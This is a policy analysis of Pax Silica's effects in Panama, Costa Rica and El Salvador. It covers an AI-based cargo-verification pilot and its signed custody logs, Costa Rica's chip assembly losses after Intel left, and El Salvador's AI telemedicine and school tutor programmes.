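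The next step is preclearance, which adds X-ray images and detailed photographs of the goods. AI models would look for items that don't match the declaration, wrong quantities, and parts of a crate that are denser or lighter than expected. Goods that passed could qualify for a registry of known parties and trusted shippers, and customs authorities could then process them in a "Fast Lane". Many countries already give trusted traders quicker clearance, but the AI checks and the plan to use one system across several countries are new.

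The last part would move these checks earlier in the supply chain and record each change of custody. The notice calls for a signed log running from "freight processing facility to destination port". The notice's broader aim is to connect records from the mine to the data centre, but the log covers only part of that journey.

### What a digital signature can prove

A digital signature is a mathematical way to show who approved a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Each company that handles the cargo has two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone else.

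When a warehouse records that it has sealed a container of eight servers, software reduces the record to a short code, often called a fingerprint. It then uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. If someone later changes "eight" to "six", the fingerprint changes too and the check fails.

Each new log entry can include the fingerprint of the previous one to protect the order of events. If someone deletes or alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The notice calls the log "immutable", but a person who controlled all the keys and all the copies could still rewrite it. The log is safer if customs, the port and the shipper each keep their own copy.

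None of this shows that the first entry was true. If a worker packs six servers and signs for eight, the signature is still valid. Customs officers in Panama can then truthfully confirm that nobody has touched the seal, and the log will be complete but list two servers too many. The signature does identify whose key approved the false entry, which may discourage some people from lying, but it is less useful if someone has stolen the key.

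### A crate of servers on the Silicon Highway

Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan sells eight AI servers, worth $2.4 million in total, to a data centre in Texas. The crate goes by ship to Balboa on Panama's Pacific coast, by truck to Colón on the Caribbean coast, and by ship again to Houston.

| Stage | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in Taiwan | The companies declare the contents, origin, value and destination, and the software finds nothing unusual | The buyer is a shell company with convincing papers |
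| Inspection at a freight warehouse | Staff X-ray and photograph the crate, and the images match eight servers | The images don't reveal that someone has replaced the processors with older ones |
| Registry | The manufacturer's good record qualifies the crate for the Fast Lane | A smuggler has built up a good record with honest shipments |
| First signed entry | The warehouse seals the container and signs for its contents | A worker takes out two servers first and still signs for eight |
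| Arrival at Balboa | Customs officers check the seal and the log, then release the container | Officers rely on the good score and miss a warning sign |
| Truck to Colón | The driver and both terminals sign for the container | A thief opens it on the road and fits a copied seal |
| Arrival in Houston | The port signs the last entry, and US customs makes its own decision | The buyer later sends the servers to a forbidden destination |

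During Phase 1 the Taiwanese warehouse's participation would probably have to be voluntary, because the pilot covers only Panama. If the warehouse refused, the signed log would begin at Balboa, after most of the journey. Panama could confirm what arrived, but it would have to rely on the shipper's account of where the servers had been.

The end of the journey matters more for export controls. Since 2022 Washington has tried to keep its most advanced chips from reaching China through third countries, and Bean suggests that real-time cargo data could help enforce such rules. The log could show that a container had disappeared on the way or arrived at the wrong port, but not what the buyer did with the servers after delivery, unless the data centre also reported their location.

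This crate might go by air rather than by sea. It would weigh about 1.2 tonnes packed, so air freight at $7 per kilogram would cost about $8,400. A sea voyage could take a month longer. If the owner borrows at 10% a year, tying up $2.4 million for that month costs $20,000, not counting shipping charges or lost computing work. Sea freight makes more sense for transformers, batteries, cooling equipment and minerals. The system could also handle air freight, and the pilot might involve more finished servers at Panama's airport than at its ports.

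### What Panama already has

Panama's customs service has already installed scanners that produce 3D images of container cargo at land crossings and at the Colón Free Zone, according to Diálogo Américas, a magazine published by the US military's Southern Command. The new system would need to combine these images with shipping documents and spot differences between them.

A private company, International Shipping Compliance (ISC), also offers part of what the State Department wants, through a cargo-security platform it developed with the American company BigBear.ai. The platform's first user is Panama Transshipment Group, the country's largest logistics operator, according to Biometric Update's *BigBear.ai deploys biometric cargo security system in Panama*. The platform uses biometric checks to link each driver to a vehicle and a container, which could help on the road from Balboa to Colón.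 According to a statement about the system in Cyprus Shipping News, even the best customs services can physically inspect only a fraction of the world's cargo.

One prospective applicant asked the State Department whether it wanted to build on ISC's system or start afresh. The department replied that the new platform would connect to the many programs that shippers, ports and customs already use, rather than stand alone. ISC could therefore be a partner or a source of data, but the reply does not commit the department to using ISC's technology.

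Connecting the systems of the port terminals, customs and the canal authority may be the hardest technical job. Five companies operate the main container terminals near the canal, and the department has not specified a technical standard for the connections. Two of the operators, at Balboa and Cristóbal, have only 18-month contracts that began in February 2026, after Panama's Supreme Court annulled the previous concession. New companies could take over those two terminals during the pilot, and some of the connections might then need rebuilding.

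On 14 August, the State Department told applicants that it did not require them to work in Spanish, although it would consider their experience in Panama. A Spanish version of the system seems essential, since the project includes training Panamanian officials to use it on their own.

### Customs clearance and the canal queue

The Fast Lane concerns only customs, and faster clearance would not move a ship forward in the queue for the canal. Customs officers decide whether goods can enter or leave Panama, while the Panama Canal Authority, an independent government agency, decides when ships can pass.

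Malay Mail, in a report from the news agency AFP, compares the platform to a digital passport for components crossing the canal. But a container that stays on its ship does not normally need Panamanian customs clearance, so the Fast Lane would save it no time there. It would mainly benefit cargo unloaded in Panama to be sold there, stored in a free zone or moved to another ship. For other cargo, the signed log might still speed up clearance at the destination.

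The canal authority has its own system for allocating passages. In October it announced the next round of long-term slots, for January to April 2027, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Canal Announces Allocation Program for Neopanamax & Panamax Locks* (2026). Each slot is for a whole ship, which may carry thousands of containers of mixed goods. When drought forced the authority to reduce daily passages in 2023, the customs status of one crate would not have affected its ship's passage.

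The Neutrality Treaty of 1977 also limits what Panama could offer, because it requires that ships of all nations pass through the canal under the same conditions and pay the same charges. American and Panamanian warships and their support vessels can go to the head of the line in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service, but this exception does not cover commercial ships carrying AI servers.

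The pilot as planned does not appear to conflict with the treaty, because it changes how customs treats goods and leaves the canal's treatment of ships alone. A conflict could arise if Panama gave ships earlier slots or lower tolls for carrying cargo approved under Pax Silica. Panama should also be careful about who can join the registry, because World Trade Organization rules allow faster clearance for trusted companies but forbid arbitrary discrimination between them. Its legal position would be stronger if a Chinese or Brazilian shipper could qualify by meeting the same standards as other companies.

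### Why Costa Rica is on the list and Chile is not

The funding notice's 21 priority countries and economies include Panama and Costa Rica but not Argentina, Chile or El Salvador. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU are also missing, although all three joined Pax Silica before the notice appeared. Indonesia, Taiwan, Turkey and Vietnam are listed without having signed the Declaration, so signing was evidently neither required for inclusion nor enough to secure it.

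The State Department told applicants that activities must take place in the listed countries and economies. The version of the notice it posted on 14 August, seven weeks after the Latin American signatures, had the same list.

The department has not explained its choices. Officials may have drafted much of the notice before the summit, since it still refers to partnerships with 16 economies. Helberg visited Panama and Costa Rica in May, which could explain why they were already in the plan. Costa Rica also exports electronics, so it has more obvious cargo for the system than El Salvador does.

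It is harder to see why a project meant to track critical minerals leaves out Argentina and Chile. A Chilean mining company could still send copper through Panama and might be able to join the Panamanian registry. But this funding would not provide software or training to Chile's customs service, and the official record of the copper might begin only when it reached Panama.

Being on the list does not guarantee Costa Rica anything either, because the department will choose the Phase 2 countries later. If Panama used half of the $50 million and five other countries shared the rest equally, each of the five would get $5 million. That might pay for connecting one port or airport to the platform, but probably not for a national network of scanners.

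### Data control and conflicts of interest

The system would hold valuable commercial information, including who buys from whom, in what quantities and perhaps at what price. The notice does not make clear who would control this information. The State Department keeps its rights to the project's intellectual property under federal grant rules, which generally let the recipient own what it develops but also let the US government use that work, and data produced under the award, for free. It is uncertain whether a Panamanian importer's invoice would count as such data.

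The department promotes the platform as a secure alternative to the "insecure" national logistics platform of unnamed strategic competitors, which it says they could use for economic coercion. The rival platform is almost certainly LOGINK, a cargo-data platform backed by China's transport ministry. Panamanians could reasonably ask whether an American platform would create the same kind of dependence. Sovereignty is a sensitive subject in Panama, where a security agreement with Washington helped cause nationwide protests in 2025. Panama's government could reassure people by keeping the data under Panamanian law and publishing a list of the agencies that can see it.

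Conflicts of interest are a more immediate problem. A logistics company that helps build the system might have its own cargo scored by it. The company could also learn about its competitors' customers, or gain if the software rated competitors' shipments as risky. One questioner asked the department whether it would require safeguards such as outside audits, barriers to sharing information inside the company, and independent review of the recipient's own shipments.

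The State Department agreed that applicants must disclose any shipping, customs-brokerage or similar business, and any stake in how the system scores particular companies. It did not promise any of the specific safeguards and said only that the award's terms would include whatever was necessary. Those terms should be public, because disclosing a conflict to the department does not protect a rival shipper in Colón.

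Other questions show that someone feared the competition was unfair. One asked whether the State Department had given any company private guidance or had an unstated preference for a particular technology or partner. The department answered that it had given no important non-public guidance to anyone and would judge applications only by the published criteria. These are the right assurances, but outsiders can judge them better once they know who won and why.

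### Who pays after the pilot?

The State Department wants money from outside the US government to keep the system running after the pilot, but does not name a source. The most likely sources are Panama's government, the port operators and the companies that ship goods. The rules already let the project charge fees for its services during the pilot.

Whether fees would cover the system's costs depends on how many shippers use it. If it cost $5 million a year to run and handled 100,000 shipments, the fee would have to be $50 per shipment, which is trivial for a container of electronics or copper. With 5,000 shipments, the fee would rise to $1,000, and companies would weigh it against the time they saved. The operator might then be tempted to admit shippers to the registry that it should reject, since each one would bring in money.

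Charging the same fee whether a shipment passes or fails inspection would reduce that temptation. Panama's customs service could also pay for the system, on the grounds that better inspections help it collect taxes and catch drug traffickers. This would give Panama more control, but the system would have to compete with other public spending after the American money ran out.

### Panama's port and chip plans

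Panama wants more from Pax Silica than faster cargo. Its delegation to the June summit included the science secretary, Eduardo Ortega Barría, as well as the commerce minister, Julio Moltó (Sánchez, 2026, *Panamá fortalece su estrategia tecnológica en la Cumbre Pax Silica de Washington*). The government's interest in semiconductors predates the coalition. In 2023 the State Department chose Panama as a partner for developing the chip supply chain, using the same technology-security fund that is due to pay for the pilot. Assembling and testing chips would be a more realistic goal than making advanced ones, but by December 2026 no large chipmaker was known to have committed to building in Panama.

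The port plans are further advanced, and they do not depend on Pax Silica either. In September 2025 the canal authority presented a ten-year investment programme that includes two container terminals, Corozal on the Pacific side and Telfers on the Atlantic side, together worth about $2.6 billion. The programme also includes a gas pipeline beside the canal and a $1.6 billion reservoir to protect the water supply.

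The authority expected to name the qualified bidders for the terminals by the end of 2026 and award the concessions around mid-2027, according to MarineLink's *Panama Canal to Name Terminal Bidders as Expansion Plans Advance* (2026). The terminals would open in 2030 or 2031, more than a year after the pilot's planned end. Panama already has little spare capacity for moving containers between ships, so until the terminals open, a crate that clears customs quickly may still have to wait for space at the port.

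## Costa Rica's chip industry and technology services

Costa Rica's main contribution to Pax Silica is a workforce with nearly 30 years' experience in the chip industry. But when the country joined, Intel was already moving its assembly and test work, Costa Rica's biggest chip operation, to Malaysia and Vietnam. Intel had announced the move in July 2025. Neither Malaysia nor Vietnam has signed the Declaration.

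### What the government offered

According to Murillo (2026) in *País se une a iniciativa para fortalecer desarrollo de tecnologías*, Foreign Minister Manuel Tovar led the negotiations and headed the delegation in Washington on 26 June 2026. So he probably signed for Costa Rica. Officials from the foreign trade and science ministries went with him.

Tovar said membership brought Costa Rica closer to the United States, its "strategic partner", and would create opportunities for investment and economic security. He also hoped for good jobs and more specialised training. Arianna Arce, the acting foreign trade minister, described the country as a reliable partner for high-value investment. Science minister Paula Bogantes said joining was international recognition of decades of work on innovation and skills. The ministers did not promise a particular product or plant.

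### How assembly and test works

A chip factory produces wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many separate chips, known as dies. An assembly and test plant turns them into processors that a computer maker can use:

1. Machines grind the wafer thinner and saw it into individual dies.
2. Another machine places each die on a substrate, a small circuit board. Tiny solder bumps connect the two, and the substrate spreads the die's microscopic contacts out to a size that fits a server's main board.
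3. Resin fills the gap under the die, and a metal lid protects it and carries heat away.
4. Testers run the processor at different temperatures, voltages and speeds. They reject the failures and sort the rest into grades, which sell at different prices.

The work has become harder because many server processors now combine several dies in one package. If a processor has four dies and each has a 1% chance of a hidden defect, about 4% of the finished processors will fail, and most of the failures will waste three good dies. Thorough testing of the dies before assembly therefore saves a lot of money.

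### Intel's two arrivals and two departures

In 1997 Intel chose Costa Rica for an assembly and test plant, which opened the next year. By 2014 the company accounted for 27% of the country's exports, according to the OECD's *Examining the domestic semiconductor ecosystem*. Its contribution to GDP was much smaller, peaking at 0.9% in 2012. Exports included the full value of each processor, but most of that value came from silicon that Intel had made elsewhere.

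In April 2014 Intel said it would move the assembly work to Asia and cut 1,500 jobs. It kept about 1,000 people in engineering and design and planned to add 200 more, according to The Tico Times' *Intel to close Costa Rica chip assembly plant, lay off 1,500 workers* (2014). The new engineering work did not make up for the loss. Assembly and test accounted for $993 million of Intel Costa Rica's sales in 2013, while its research and business services earned only $204 million in 2016.

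Intel returned when the pandemic disrupted supply chains and American companies wanted production closer to home. It first planned to spend $350 million on a new plant in Heredia province, then raised this to $600 million. The plant had made its first export by 30 September 2021, according to CINDE's *Intel Costa Rica's Assembly and Testing Plant Begun Operations* (2021). By 2024 the company employed more than 3,400 people in the country and provided work for over 4,500 contractors, according to Intel's *Costa Rica Community Impact Report* (2024). It had also announced that it would invest another $1.2 billion over two years.

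The second closure came a year later. Intel told employees that moving the work to Malaysia and Vietnam would bring "greater efficiency and utilization" across its factories, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Faces Economic Blow as Intel, Pfizer, and Qorvo Announce Restructuring* (2025). bne IntelliNews' *Intel pulls back from Costa Rica in fresh blow to manufacturing hub* quotes Juan Ignacio González Arias of the consultancy CIHubs as saying the closure would eliminate 1,400 skilled jobs. That would leave Intel with about 2,000 employees in the country. The article also mentions 4,500 local suppliers, probably a mistake for the 4,500 contractors.

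In spring 2026, Intel was moving some of its assembly and test lines from Costa Rica to Ho Chi Minh City. The lines will make chips for data-centre servers, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Intel relocates key assembly and testing lines to Ho Chi Minh City* (2026), which cites a report by the managers of the technology park where Intel has its plant. VOV's *Intel relocates assembly and test operations from Costa Rica to HCM City* (2026) adds that Intel is increasing its investment in Vietnam. Costa Rica was thus losing the part of its chip industry most directly connected with AI in the months before it joined Pax Silica.

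### The effect on exports

Costa Rica's trade figures mostly count Intel's assembly work as a service. Intel owned the silicon throughout, so its Costa Rican subsidiary earned a fee for processing it, and statisticians recorded that fee rather than the value of the processors.

These "transformation services" earned about $114 million a year before Intel's return and $750 million a year in the two years after it (Naranjo, 2025, *Intel to close Costa Rica assembly plant*). If Intel caused the whole increase, the closure could reduce Costa Rica's exports by about $640 million a year. The loss to the economy would be smaller, because part of the fee covered imported equipment and supplies.

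Customs figures for chips are much lower. In 2025 Costa Rica exported $37 million of processors and controllers, $21 million of amplifier chips and $34 million of other integrated circuits. It imported more chips than it exported, even with Intel's plant.

The OECD identifies only one other assembly and test company in Costa Rica, the American radio-chip maker Qorvo. It also announced in 2025 that it would move this work abroad. Qorvo was leaving after 29 years, according to Q Costa Rica's *Intel announces departure from Costa Rica*.

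### What remains and what is growing

Intel's remaining staff design chips, check that new designs work and provide business services to the rest of the company. Teradyne and Advantest, which make chip-testing machines, also have operations in Costa Rica. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, set up a service centre there in 2025. Smaller firms make circuit boards and connectors, and a local start-up, Rydev, designs chips.

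Medical devices are a much bigger business. More than 100 companies make them in Costa Rica, and their exports have reached nearly $9 billion a year, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution.

| Activity | Employees | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| Intel after the closure | About 2,000 (estimate) | Engineering and business services |
| All chip-related firms, including Intel | About 5,000 in 2022 | $92 million in the three main chip categories in 2025 |
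| Medical devices | 41,000 in 2022 | Nearly $9 billion a year |

Employment in medical devices almost quadrupled between 2010 and 2022, and the industry's value added grew fivefold. Value added by electronics firms other than Intel grew 9% over the same period. Medical-device makers are the main local buyers of electronics, but they spent only about $3 million on them in 2019, so a chip company would still have to export nearly everything it made.

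Costa Rica is also strong in business services. Multinationals employ Costa Ricans to do accounting, technical support, software development and other work for offices abroad. These services and tourism make up most of the country's service exports, which are worth well over $10 billion a year. AI tools may help these workers take on more complex jobs, but could also let companies do routine support with fewer people.

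Most electronics exporters operate under the free-trade-zone regime, whose tax rules can also apply to companies outside designated industrial parks. According to the OECD's *Understanding the policy and regulatory landscape*, a chip manufacturer near San José pays 6% tax on its profits for eight years and 15% for the next four, compared with the standard 30%. It also pays no import duties or value-added tax. A manufacturer that invests at least $10 million and employs 100 people can be exempt from profit tax for the first eight years, or the first 12 if it is outside the San José area.

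These exemptions cost the state about 1% of GDP in 2021. They help attract companies but don't necessarily keep them, as Intel's two departures show. A company can qualify again after its benefits expire if it makes a large enough new investment, which gives the government some chance to negotiate with firms considering leaving.

### American support since 2023

The United States was helping Costa Rica's chip industry well before Pax Silica, with money from the CHIPS Act's technology-security fund. The fund has $500 million over five years and is also due to pay for the Panama pilot. Costa Rica was the first of six countries to become a partner for chips, according to the business-technology site Verdict. The whole fund was smaller than Intel's $600 million investment in Heredia, so it could pay for studies and training but not for a large factory.

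Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Costa Rica to formalise the partnership and said the country had "great potential" in assembly, testing and packaging, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica's Growing Role in the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024). The State Department also funded Arizona State University's work on training and curricula in the partner countries.

In March 2024 the Costa Rican government declared the chip industry to be of national interest and published its own plan. Invest in Costa Rica's *Costa Rica Semiconductor Roadmap* (2024) presents the country as a safe, stable place where companies can make supply chains less vulnerable. The plan covers workforce training, tax incentives, the search for investors and simpler regulation. The foreign trade ministry later formed a working group with chip companies and 12 academic institutions.

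The partnership was also meant to include a thorough review of the industry. The OECD began the review in 2023 and published it in 2026 as *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Costa Rica*. It recommends more scientific and technical education, better English teaching, easier visas for foreign experts, support for local suppliers, and investment in roads, ports and airports.

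The OECD still describes Costa Rica as "emerging as a location of interest" for some of the largest chip companies, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of Intel's and Qorvo's departures. But its advice on skills and suppliers remains useful, because design, testing equipment and medical devices need many of the same ones.

By December 2026, American support had led to a better-informed policy and some training, but no known new assembly and test plant. Applied Materials' service centre benefited Costa Rica, but there is no public evidence that CHIPS Act money brought it there.

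### The 5G rules and Huawei

Costa Rica had also sided with Washington on telecommunications equipment before joining Pax Silica. In August 2023 the government issued a cybersecurity decree for 5G mobile networks. Among other things, it treats suppliers as high-risk if they are based in a country that has not joined the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. China has not joined the convention, so the decree effectively excludes Huawei and ZTE from Costa Rica's 5G networks without naming them.

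The government had good reason to worry about security. In 2022 the ransomware group Conti had crippled the finance ministry and other public bodies, and the president had declared a national emergency. But the Budapest Convention is a poor test of equipment. It commits governments to outlaw certain computer activities and help one another investigate them, so a country's membership does not show whether a company's antennas or software are safe. Applied literally in 2023, the rule would also have excluded Samsung, because South Korea, later a founding member of Pax Silica, had not joined the convention either.

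Huawei challenged the decree in the Costa Rican courts, arguing that it discriminated against the company. Huawei had supplied much of the existing mobile network of ICE, the state electricity and telecommunications company. The decree was still in force when the regulator auctioned 5G frequencies to private operators in January 2025.

ICE's own 5G network has been slower to arrive. Murillo also reported that on the day Costa Rica joined Pax Silica, the comptroller general, who reviews public contracts, extended the deadline for deciding appeals over ICE's 5G tender. Replacing a familiar supplier can be expensive, and a long dispute delays the service for customers. But changing suppliers is harder once a network is in place, so a government that distrusts a company should decide whether to use it before building the network.

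The Declaration does not require members to adopt such rules, but Costa Rica's rules make it easier for Washington to call the country a trusted partner. They could also help American exporters. In its *Costa Rica Country Commercial Guide*, the US International Trade Administration expects the country's move to 5G to create demand for American cybersecurity products.

### New activity since June 2026

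Costa Rica has kept looking for chip investors. In February its trade and investment agency opened an office in Silicon Valley aimed at technology and semiconductor companies, according to PROCOMER (2026). In October the agency promoted the country at SEMICON West, the industry's main American trade fair (PROCOMER, 2026). It had also attended the previous year.

A private training scheme called Skill Forward followed in November. It offers courses and certificates for chip companies and high-tech business services, The Costa Rica News reported in *Private Initiative to Train High-Tech and Semiconductor Talent in Costa Rica* (2026). Both companies and workers can apply, and the scheme aims to match short courses to employers' needs, according to *Iniciativa busca capacitar personal en industria de semiconductores y alta tecnología* (Murillo, 2026).

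Costa Rica is also joining the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which sets common rules for digital trade and data flows. Legislators approved its entry by 53 votes to none in May, and the foreign trade minister has since delivered the accession document in New Zealand, according to Marcasur's *Costa Rica Advances Toward Membership in Global Digital Trade Bloc* (2026). The agreement could help software and business-service exporters, but it is separate from Pax Silica.

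None of these steps is known to have resulted from the June signature. Costa Rica is also on the priority list for the cargo-verification system, but only as a possible location for its second phase.

### Could membership bring assembly and test back?

Intel's reference to "utilization" points to the biggest obstacle, which is that a plant costs more per processor when it makes fewer of them. If the cost of a $600 million plant is spread over ten years, it comes to $60 million a year, or $6 per processor if the plant makes 10 million a year and $12 if it makes 5 million. A company with spare capacity in Asia can therefore save money by closing one plant and moving its work to the others.

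Wages matter less, but they still matter. If each of the 1,400 workers cost $10,000 a year less in Asia, Intel would save $14 million a year. Costa Rica's stronger currency has also raised labour costs for foreign companies. A salary of one million colones cost a foreign company about $1,450 in mid-2022, when a dollar bought around 690 colones. In January 2025, when a dollar bought 511, the same salary cost about $1,960, or 35% more.

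Intel's former workers are an advantage for a new employer, but they will find other jobs or move away if no plant opens soon. The number of graduates each year in chip-related subjects rose from 603 in 2000 to 3,035 in 2022, but fewer than 5% of the 2022 graduates had postgraduate training. Science and engineering make up 16% of Costa Rican degrees, compared with a world average of 23%. Weak English is another problem because most equipment manuals are in English, according to the OECD's *Assessment and recommendations*.

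Training schemes would need to grow considerably to make a difference. Intel's first joint course with the national training institute, in 2022, had 14 students, who spent three days a week at the company and two in class. The Foundry School might eventually help train instructors and managers, if it admits foreign participants.

Renewable sources provided 99% of Costa Rica's electricity in 2022, which appeals to companies with climate targets. But about two-thirds came from hydropower, and increasingly dry seasons make hydropower less dependable. The OECD recommends more solar and wind power, better transmission lines and more competition in a market that ICE dominates.

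Congested roads are less of a problem for processors than for commuters and heavy cargo, because processors are light and valuable enough to ship by air. But only one of Costa Rica's airports handles much cargo, so a large new plant would also need more freight capacity.

The United States put a 15% tariff on Costa Rican goods in August 2025, despite the two countries' free-trade agreement, but exempted most chips. That same month, President Trump announced a plan for a 100% tariff on imported semiconductors, with exemptions for companies that manufacture in the United States.

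A chip tariff could be especially damaging to an assembly plant, because US customs usually treats the place of assembly as a chip's country of origin. If a Costa Rican plant did $50 of work on a processor worth $1,000, even a 15% tariff on the full value would be $150, three times what the plant had added. If Malaysia and Vietnam faced the same tariff, Costa Rica would not be at a disadvantage to them, but companies would have a reason to do the work in the United States. A lower rate for Pax Silica members would give Costa Rica a clear advantage, but the Declaration contains no promise on tariffs.

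Costa Rica competes with Malaysia and Vietnam, which have large plants, established suppliers and now the work Intel moved from Costa Rica. It also competes with nearby Mexico, which already has a fairly strong chip industry as well as its server factories. The OECD has reviewed Mexico's industry too, and a summary in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Mexico* (2026) shows that Mexico also has problems with electricity, water and the cost of protecting goods on the road.

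Companies looking for a base in the region are also interested in Panama, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala and Paraguay, according to CSIS's *Latin America's Role in De-Risking Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Two of these four countries are in Pax Silica, as are India and the Philippines, which both want chip-packaging plants and have cheaper labour than Costa Rica. Membership therefore does little to set Costa Rica apart from its competitors.

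The US government has not used its influence to keep Intel's work in Costa Rica. In August 2025, a month after Intel announced the closure, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the company, but as a passive investor, and the transfer to Vietnam went ahead.

Another large assembly and test plant is therefore unlikely unless a company needs extra capacity and the United States offers something more valuable than Pax Silica membership, such as lower tariffs or a long-term purchase contract. Smaller projects are more realistic. Costa Rica could attract more work designing chips, testing new designs and maintaining chipmaking equipment, where engineers' experience matters more and a company does not need to fill a $600 million plant.

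## El Salvador's digital public services and technology investment

El Salvador has no chip industry and no large mines, so it joined Pax Silica mainly as a user of American AI. Its government runs a national telemedicine service on Google's technology and is putting AI tutors into public schools. These projects make the country a useful showcase for American suppliers, but its small power system and shortage of trained workers limit how much AI infrastructure it could host.

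El Salvador might also mine metals one day. It lifted a seven-year-old ban on metal mining in 2024, and 153 faith organisations have since called for the country's environment and fragile water supply to be protected, according to Pax Christi International. But most of the interest is in gold, which is not in short supply for AI hardware.

### Checking the ambassador's claims

According to Dinero, Ambassador Milena Mayorga said El Salvador was one of the first countries to use AI to improve services for citizens, with help from international specialists led by Stacy Herbert. Herbert, a former broadcaster, heads the government's Bitcoin office.

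The claim is too broad. Prosecutors in Buenos Aires were already using an AI system to draft legal opinions in 2018, and El Salvador was well behind Chile and Argentina in the UN's 2024 ranking of digital government. Mayorga has a better case in health, because few countries have brought generative AI into a national medical service so quickly.

Claims that El Salvador leads the region in other fields are mostly weaker. The country has no known data centre comparable to Google's or Microsoft's in Chile. It passed a nuclear energy law in 2024 and signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation with the United States in 2025, but it has no reactor.

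El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but few people used it, and the government ended its compulsory acceptance in 2025. The rights group Cristosal put the cost of the experiment at $329 million, according to El Salvador Now's *Bukele Hands Over Medical Management in El Salvador to Google's AI* (2026), a translation of an El País report. The planned Bitcoin City was never built. This poor record is a good reason to judge the AI programmes by their results, though it does not mean they will fail too.

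### DoctorSV, the telemedicine service

President Nayib Bukele's government launched DoctorSV in November 2025 with Google and CAF, the Latin American development bank. Patients use the free mobile app to get treatment for non-emergency conditions, according to LatinNews' *In brief* (2026). They talk to a doctor by video while an AI system listens and summarises the conversation. The system also shows the doctor relevant clinical guidance and possible diagnoses, according to Diario La Página's *Doctor SV apuesta por la inteligencia artificial como herramienta de apoyo* (2026). The doctor can then send an electronic prescription, and the patient collects the medicine free from a pharmacy.

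DoctorSV provided 5.4 million consultations in its first year and had two million registered users and 3,300 doctors, according to its managers (Díaz Díaz, *DoctorSV acumuló 5,4 millones de consulta en El Salvador*, 2026). That is about 14,800 consultations a day, roughly half the 30,000 that a government official had given as the target (Prensa Latina, 2026). Officials also said that 1.4 million downloads meant a quarter of the population had the app (Periódico Equilibrium, *DoctorSV registra 5.4 millones de consultas en primer año*, 2026). Based on the IMF's population figure of 6.43 million, the share is 22%, or less if some people downloaded the app more than once.

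The managers report that 97% of patients are satisfied, but patients can judge a consultation's speed and politeness more easily than the accuracy of the diagnosis. In a better test, independent doctors would review a random sample of consultations and count the patients who later needed hospital treatment for something the service had missed. No such evaluation is known. El Salvador Now's *DoctorSV, One More Fragment of the Health System* (2026) argues that nobody outside the government can evaluate the app until officials publish its objective and the evidence for it.

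DoctorSV costs about $10 million a month, according to an IMF report cited in *FMI plantea que salvadoreños paguen por usar DoctorSV* (Puente, 2026). That would be about $22 per consultation in the first year, which seems reasonable if it includes medicines. It is less clear who will keep paying. CAF's $77 million loan would cover less than eight months at that rate, and the government asked for another $46.1 million in July, according to *Gobierno pide $46.1 millones para financiar la segunda Fase* (Alegria, 2026).

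The IMF recognised the service's good results but recommended that patients who are not vulnerable pay part of the cost, without specifying who would count as vulnerable. It also wanted more transparency and less duplication of the public health system. The economist Carolina Vásquez warned that the government's austerity measures could deepen inequality, according to Diario Co Latino's *Economista alerta sobre sostenibilidad de DoctorSV y posibles copagos* (2026).

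A fair evaluation of DoctorSV would compare it with the clinics that lost staff to austerity. *Bukele's Close Friend Wins Contract in A.I. Health Experiment* (Alvarado and Reyes, 2026) reports that the government has laid off thousands of primary-care workers since 2025 and that the app is one of its main ways of replacing them. A video call is much better than no care, but a remote doctor cannot vaccinate a child or feel a patient's abdomen.

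Alvarado and Reyes also examined a contract to store and dispense the programme's medicines. In May 2026 the government awarded it to a pharmacy chain run by Erick Vega, a close friend of Bukele, who is godfather to one of Vega's sons. The bidding was open for only three and a half hours. Fourteen companies bid, but such a short deadline favours anyone who knows about the contract in advance. Vega did not answer the reporters' questions.

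Díaz Díaz reported that some of the service's doctors have complained of verbal abuse, shortened breaks and threats not to renew their contracts. These complaints matter for patients too, because a tired or intimidated doctor may be quicker to accept the software's suggested diagnosis.

### AI tutors and Grok in schools

The school programme began with ten schools in 2024 and aims to reach about 500,000 pupils with support from the World Bank, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). The AI tutor sets exercises, answers questions and adjusts the work to each pupil's level. Pupils still have ordinary lessons with a teacher.

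In September 2026, Bukele announced that pupils at 171 pilot schools had matched the averages of Germany and Sweden in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. This would be a large improvement, since in the 2022 round, which Bukele used for the comparison, El Salvador scored 343 points in mathematics and Germany scored 475.

The result is evidence about those schools, but not about the whole country. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports that the pupils took PISA for Schools, a test for individual schools that is related to PISA, and that the World Bank pointed out the difference between the two. Only 1,198 pupils took it, an average of seven per school.

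Carranza (2026) reported in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* that Bukele, after criticism, conceded that the schools were not a representative sample. Officials had chosen schools with adequate buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part. The schools also received teacher training and other support, so Bukele did not credit the tutors alone.

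More than 1,000 schools now use the programme, and Bukele wants it in every public school within 18 months. The education ministry could measure how much the tutors help by drawing lots to decide which of the remaining schools start first, then comparing their pupils with those at schools still waiting.

It is unclear how much of this involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025 xAI and the government announced that Grok would reach more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. They did not announce a price. In August 2026 Bukele replied to Musk's post about the project with a promise of "fantastic news" (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas*). The test results followed days later, but the pilot had started several months before the xAI agreement, so Grok cannot explain all of the improvement.

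The choice of Grok also raised safety questions, because the chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in July 2025. A version for schools can have stricter filters, but teachers would need to know how well those filters work. Jouli (2026), in *El Salvador*, objects more generally to the power that technology companies are gaining over the country's digital education.

### Google's agreement and other plans

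Google works with the state under a seven-year agreement from 2023, worth at least $500 million. This is probably what the government will spend on Google's services, not money Google will invest in El Salvador. That would average at least $71 million a year, or about $11 per person. The government has kept project information secret, so outsiders cannot check what it is buying or what leaving the agreement early would cost.

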